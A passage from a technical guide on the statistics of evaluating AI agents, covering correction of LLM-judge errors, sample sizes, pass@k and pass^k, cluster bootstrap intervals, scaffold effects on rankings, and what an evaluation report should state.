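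To estimate a pass rate of about 73 per cent to within 5 points, a team needs about 305 random labels without a judge, or about 210 with PPI++, the judge in the table and 1,000 judged runs. Lee and colleagues give an example where about 200 labels produce a Rogan-Gladen interval less than 10 points wide in total. Their example is a special case because its numbers (p = 0.3, q0 = 0.7, q1 = 0.9) imply a true pass rate of zero, which cuts off the lower half of the interval.

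Merad and colleagues recommend at least 50 labels for each group of runs that the team estimates separately. Below that, the usual interval formulas become unreliable, and the team should use a bootstrap, which recalculates the estimate many times on resampled data. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) offers another option for small samples. Its method estimates the pass rate and the judge's error rates together, but keeps the error rates within a range that the labels make plausible. This reduced the mean squared error by up to 9 per cent, or about 30 per cent when the researchers divided the data by the judge's confidence. If that range is wrong, the estimate will be biased.

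### When correction fails

A correction cannot add information that is missing from the judge's verdicts. In *PROBE* (2026), a study of policy compliance by agents, two of the researchers labelled 208 cases and disagreed on only one. The LLM judge flagged 159 of the other 207 as violations, and its agreement with the researchers' labels was close to chance. When agreement is at chance level, q0 + q1 equals 1, and the Rogan-Gladen formula divides by zero. Just above that level, the formula's estimate has a very large margin of error.

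A judge can also fail by flagging too little. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), a committee of three recent models (Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3) looked for policy violations. On a sample of 30 runs from one benchmark, the committee agreed with people on 24 but found only 1 of the 5 violations that people found. These counts imply that q0 was 0.20 and q1 was 0.92, so q0 + q1 − 1 was 0.12. The Rogan-Gladen correction would magnify any error in the committee's pass rate about eightfold, and the estimate of q0 comes from only five runs.

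The coffee company's quality gate, which failed none of its 220 test conversations, is the extreme case. With p = 1, q1 = 1 and q0 = 0, Rogan-Gladen becomes 0/0. PPI still gives a valid estimate, but it depends only on the human labels. If people pass 70 per cent of the sample, the estimate is 100 + (70 − 100) = 70 per cent.

The most misleading failures come from using error rates measured on a different agent. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 on exam questions with known answers. In biology, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher. But the judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's, with q0 + q1 − 1 at 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen.

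| Method for the biology comparison | Gemma's lead over Qwen | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 points | |
| Judge's raw pass rates | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, one set of error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Sharing the error rates between models gave a worse result than the raw one and appeared to provide strong evidence for the wrong model. Only PPI++ got the direction right, and even its interval missed the true difference. Fiedler therefore recommends reporting q0, q1 and their intervals for each model, and drawing a weaker conclusion when q0 + q1 − 1 is low or differs between models.

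Similar error rates don't guarantee a correct comparison either. In mathematics, the two models performed almost equally, and the judge's accuracy differed so little between them that the difference could be chance. Rogan-Gladen with shared error rates still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

Fiedler graded exam answers, but the problem could easily be as bad for agents. In the simulated refund desk, the judge that checked each step caught nearly all the skipped checks but very few of the invented promises. Its q0 would fall sharply if a new version of the agent skipped fewer checks and invented more promises, even if the number of bad runs stayed the same.

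### When to label again

Whether old labels remain useful depends on what has changed.

| What changed | What the team should do | New labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's model, prompt or software | Run the new judge on the labelled runs and recalculate its error rates | None, unless the team used those runs to design the new judge |
| The agent's model, prompt or scaffold | Label a random sample of the new agent's runs | Yes |
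| The policy or the criteria for success | Correct the references, and relabel any old runs that the change affects | Yes |
| The mix of customer requests | Label a sample of recent runs, and compare the judge's error rates with the old ones | Yes |

Human labels can be reused when the judge changes because they describe the agent's runs. Changing the agent requires more labeling. PPI always needs human labels for runs of the agent under test, and Rogan-Gladen can reuse the judge's old error rates only if a labeled sample of the new agent's runs shows that they still hold.

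A live service can change without anyone noticing, so it needs some fresh labels even when the team has changed nothing. Correcting scores with labelled runs assumes that those runs resemble the ones being corrected. Merad and colleagues say this is the assumption teams break most often, typically because the labels are older. They recommend at least 50 labels in each batch. At $5 a label, a weekly batch of 50 would cost $250.

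Checking the failure rate every week also makes false alarms likely. If each check has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is 93 per cent. Merad and colleagues instead use a *confidence sequence*, a series of bounds calculated so that the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen limit, however often the team checks. Their version tracks the average over the service's whole history, so after a long stable period it reacts slowly when the agent gets worse. They suggest averaging only recent batches to make it more sensitive.

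## Repeating runs and reporting the result

A pass rate can mislead if the agent attempted each task only once, even after the team corrects for its judge's errors. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified with three models and two scaffolds. Scores based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. Scores varied even at temperature 0, a setting meant to make a model's output as predictable as possible. A reported improvement of 2 or 3 points may therefore be due to chance.

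In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) ran each configuration of a programming agent five times on four scientific tasks. In 42 per cent of configurations, the agent finished in some runs but not in others. Among genuine attempts, differences between configurations explained only 46 per cent of the variation in scores, and the rest was variation between runs of the same configuration. Averaging five runs would raise the share explained by configuration to about 81 per cent, which fits their advice to run each configuration about five times when comparing them.

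### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

*pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k runs at the same task succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all k succeed. An agent that succeeds 75 per cent of the time has a pass@3 of 98 per cent and a pass^3 of 42 per cent (0.75³). Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough and pass^k for agents that have to be consistent. A programmer can test three proposed fixes and keep the one that works, but a shop can't easily take back a wrong refund.

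An evaluator has to estimate both from n runs, of which c succeeded:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n, so n must be at least k. With 6 successes in 8 runs, 20 of the 56 possible groups of three runs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 20/56, or 36 per cent. Cubing the observed 75 per cent success rate would give 42 per cent. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, show that this shortcut overestimates pass^3 on average, because a lucky result raises the cube by more than an equally unlucky one lowers it.

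The evaluator should calculate pass^k for each task and then average the results. Suppose an agent succeeds 90 per cent of the time on one task and 50 per cent on another. Its pass^3 is 73 per cent on the first and 12.5 per cent on the second, which averages to 43 per cent. Cubing the average success rate of 70 per cent would give only 34 per cent.

The two measures can also show what kind of improvement an agent has made. Milletarì and Kundu tested a Qwen model before and after extra training, on business tasks in five settings. Its average success rate rose in all five (from 48 to 62 per cent in banking support, for example), but its pass@20 hardly changed. The training had mostly made it more consistent at tasks it could already do sometimes. Despite the higher average in banking, the observed success rate fell on 28 of the 104 tasks, though some of those falls were probably due to chance.

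### Resampling whole tasks

Runs of the same task are not independent evidence about how an agent will do on other tasks. If an agent has failed a task 20 times, it will probably fail the 21st time too, and that failure adds almost nothing. Milletarì and Kundu split the uncertainty into two parts:

variance of the average = (variance between tasks + variance within a task / runs per task) / number of tasks

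More runs shrink only the second part, while more tasks shrink both.

In Im's study of 90 tasks with 24 runs each, the judge and the final-state check agreed on 56.2 per cent of runs. If every run were independent, the 95 per cent interval would be 54.1 to 58.3 per cent. Im resampled whole tasks instead, and the interval was 49.6 to 62.7 per cent, about three times as wide. For this figure, the 2,160 runs were worth about 220 independent ones. The method, called a cluster bootstrap, works like this:

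1. Draw 90 tasks at random from the 90, putting each one back after drawing it. Some tasks will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Take all 24 runs of every task drawn, and calculate the score.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times.
4. Drop the lowest and highest 2.5 per cent of the scores. The remaining range is the 95 per cent interval.

Im sampled the airline and retail tasks separately to keep their proportions fixed. The 24 runs covered two models, each run three times with each of four safeguard set-ups, so the interval describes that mixture rather than a single agent.

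The next table applies the variance formula to an agent whose true success rates across tasks are spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent.

| Tasks | Runs of each | Total runs | 95% margin for similar tasks in general | 95% margin for these tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1 | 90 | ±10.3 points | ±8.4 points |
| 90 | 5 | 450 | ±7.1 | ±3.8 |
| 90 | 24 | 2,160 | ±6.2 | ±1.7 |
| 270 | 8 | 2,160 | ±3.9 | ±1.7 |

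A team needs the wider margin to estimate how its agent will handle new requests. After about five runs, writing new tasks improves that estimate more than repeating the same ones. The narrower margin is enough to check whether a new version does worse on the same tasks. Neither margin accounts for differences between the test tasks and the real work.

To compare two agents, an evaluator should draw the same tasks for both and calculate an interval for the difference between their scores. Checking whether the agents' separate intervals overlap is a poor substitute because it ignores that both faced the same easy and hard tasks. *DeltaScience* (2026), a benchmark of 65 scientific tasks with five runs each, distinguished 45 of 55 pairs of agents using intervals for the difference. These intervals are only approximate when there are very few tasks, and *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents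 for Data Engineering* (2026) acknowledges this limitation for its 15 tasks.

### How scaffolds and time limits change rankings

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, tested five models in several scaffolds. These are the results for two of the models on 63 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4:

| Scaffold | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 57.1% | 49.2% |
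| DeepSeek Harness | 34.9% | 52.4% |
| PI | 30.2% | 60.3% |
| openJiuwen | 41.3% | 54.0% |

Li and colleagues scored only one run per task, so each gap between models has a margin of error of roughly 17 points. Claude's lead in OpenHands could be chance, but GPT's lead in PI is too large for that. Their transcripts suggest one reason a scaffold suits some models better than others. PI sets no time limit on commands, so a command that hangs can block the whole run, but GPT set its own limits on most of its commands.

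Other studies found smaller effects. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found that changing the scaffold moved a model's pass rate by at most 8 points, and that most of the differences could have been chance. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) found that changing the scaffold altered the result on a median of 13 per cent of hard tasks, the same share as running the agent again. It also found real effects for particular pairings of model and scaffold, but no scaffold was consistently best across seven models.

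Rankings of complete agents are much more reliable than rankings of the models inside them. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimated how well rankings on 22 benchmarks would hold up under new conditions, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rankings of fixed model and scaffold pairs scored 0.94 to 0.99, while rankings of models alone scored 0.15 to 0.84. Because so few scaffolds were tested, even unlimited extra tasks would raise the scores for models alone by at most about 0.10. Ranking models reliably therefore requires testing them in several scaffolds.

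The time limit also affects results. Wiedmann and colleagues gave agents 5, 10 or 20 minutes. With more time, all three Qwen models finished more runs, but the average score on finished runs rose only for the largest model and fell for the two smaller ones. The smaller models may have spent the extra minutes on an approach that was not working and then submitted the result. For Claude Sonnet 5, the time limit affected results more than anything else the researchers varied, including how much information the agent received.

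### What a report should state

A reader needs enough detail to repeat the test and to see what the score leaves out. Here is a compact report on an invented support agent:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Agent | Exact model version and reasoning setting, scaffold version, list of 14 tools |
| Tests | Version 6 of the task set, 90 tasks, 5 runs each |
| Limits | 10 minutes, 40 steps and $1 per run |
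| Outcome | 72% of runs passed (95% interval 65 to 79, resampling tasks); pass^3 55% |
| Tool use | 6% of passing runs skipped a required check |
| Memory | 81% on tasks with a changed fact; 97% with the facts in the prompt |
| Cost | $0.18 per run, $0.25 per success |
| Graders | Version of each check; judge's model and prompt; on 200 labelled runs, the judge passed 95% of good runs and failed 60% of bad ones |
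| Excluded runs | 7 of 450, because the database server stopped; counting them as failures gives 71% |

Outcome, tool use and memory need separate scores because a combined score can hide important differences between agents. An agent that reaches the right outcome in 90 per cent of runs but follows the tool rules in 50 per cent has the same average as one that scores 70 per cent on both. A shop might be willing to release only the second agent.

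Cost per success is the cost of all runs, including failures, divided by the number of successes. In tests by Li and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra cost $4.66 per task in PI and $19.94 in DeepSeek Harness, or about $7.70 and $38 per success. Claude in PI cost about $67 per success. Differences in cost between scaffolds are better established than differences in pass rate. Vats and Golev found up to a 40-fold difference in tokens per solved task.

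Repeated runs multiply the cost of an evaluation, as Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* points out. Five runs of those 63 tasks would cost about $1,470 with GPT in PI and $6,280 in DeepSeek Harness. Bjarnason and colleagues advise calculating the number of runs from the smallest difference the team needs to detect.

Evaluators should set the rule for excluding runs before anyone sees the scores. Sediqin and colleagues exclude runs that failed because of the infrastructure, using signs such as exhausted credit, a dead sandbox or an absence of tool calls. The last sign is ambiguous, because an agent that refuses a task may also call no tools. Runs can also fail because the agent's environment differs from the grader's. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), 13 runs failed because two scaffolds gave the agent a different version of a program from the one the grader used.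 Reporting the score with and without such runs shows readers how much excluding them changes the result.

Many papers report little about how reliable their graders are. Caban surveyed 55 papers on evaluation and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement, such as kappa. Some of the 26 graded only with a program, so they had no second grader to compare it with. They could still have reported how often people found the program's grades wrong.

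### Do errors in tasks, users and judges multiply?

In August 2026, Caban argued that an evaluation's errors compound. An evaluation that loses 30 per cent of its validity through poor tasks, 20 per cent through unrealistic simulated users and 25 per cent through poor judging keeps at most 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75, or 42 per cent, of its validity. Someone who checked only the judge would estimate 75 per cent.

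Caban calls this a heuristic, not a theorem, and it assumes that the three kinds of error are independent. Suppose that out of 100 runs, 30 have a faulty task, 20 an unrealistic customer and 25 a wrong verdict. If the errors are independent, about 42 runs have none (0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75). If they overlap as much as possible, 70 runs have none, and if they never overlap, only 25 do. Caban warns that shared biases could make the true figure lower than the product when one company's models write the tasks, play the customer and judge the result. Overlapping errors could also make it higher, so the product is not an upper limit in general.

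Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out, so the number of affected runs does not determine the error in the score.

The three factors are also different kinds of quantity. The first is a share of valid tasks, and the second measures how closely simulated results match real ones. The third is an agreement coefficient like kappa, and a kappa of 0.75 does not mean that 25 per cent of the verdicts are wrong.

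The published estimates don't settle the question. Caban examined five benchmark configurations but didn't calculate a total for any of them, because the judging factor was undefined or unmeasured in each. The task validity estimate for τ-bench's retail section uses the do-nothing agent's 38 per cent pass rate on the airline tasks instead of its 6 per cent pass rate on the retail tasks.

The argument still supports measuring each source of error separately, since a better judge can't repair a faulty task. Simulated customers deserve more attention than they usually get. Caban cites a comparison of simulated and real users on τ-bench's retail tasks, in which the simulation's calibration error was 11.7 per cent for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 per cent for speakers of African American Vernacular English. He recommends running at least 50 tasks with both real and simulated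 users and reporting the results by speaker group.

### Keeping the tests useful

Once an agent passes every solvable task in a test set, its score can't show further progress. According to Anthropic, the code-review company Qodo was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because Qodo's tests didn't capture the model's gains on longer tasks. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) suggests that a new benchmark should be hard enough that the best models initially score between 0.1 and 10 per cent. That difficulty suits a public benchmark meant to last, but a company deciding whether to release a support agent needs tasks as hard as its customers' requests.

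A team that turns easy tasks into regression tests must allow for chance failures. If an agent passes each of 100 tasks 99 per cent of the time, it will pass all of them in only 37 per cent of test sessions. Rerunning a failed task until it passes would hide a real decline, because that amounts to scoring by pass@k. The team should set the number of reruns beforehand and count every result. If the pass rate on a task had fallen from 99 to 80 per cent, ten reruns would include at least one failure about nine times out of ten.

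Test answers can leak into an agent through its scaffold as well as through the model's training data. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) cites a report that one of τ-bench's official agents loads worked examples that overlap with the benchmark's airline test tasks. A team can also gradually overfit an agent to its own tasks by adjusting the prompt until the agent passes them. The team should set aside some tasks that nobody uses for development, and regularly add new ones from recent failures. If the agent does much better on the old tasks than on new ones of similar difficulty, the old scores are probably too high.

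Someone has to be responsible for maintaining the evaluation. Anthropic found that it worked best to have a dedicated team look after the shared software while product teams and subject experts wrote most of the tasks. Whoever changes a task or a reference answer should give the task set a new version number and rerun the previous agent on it. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether a change in the score came from the agent or the test.
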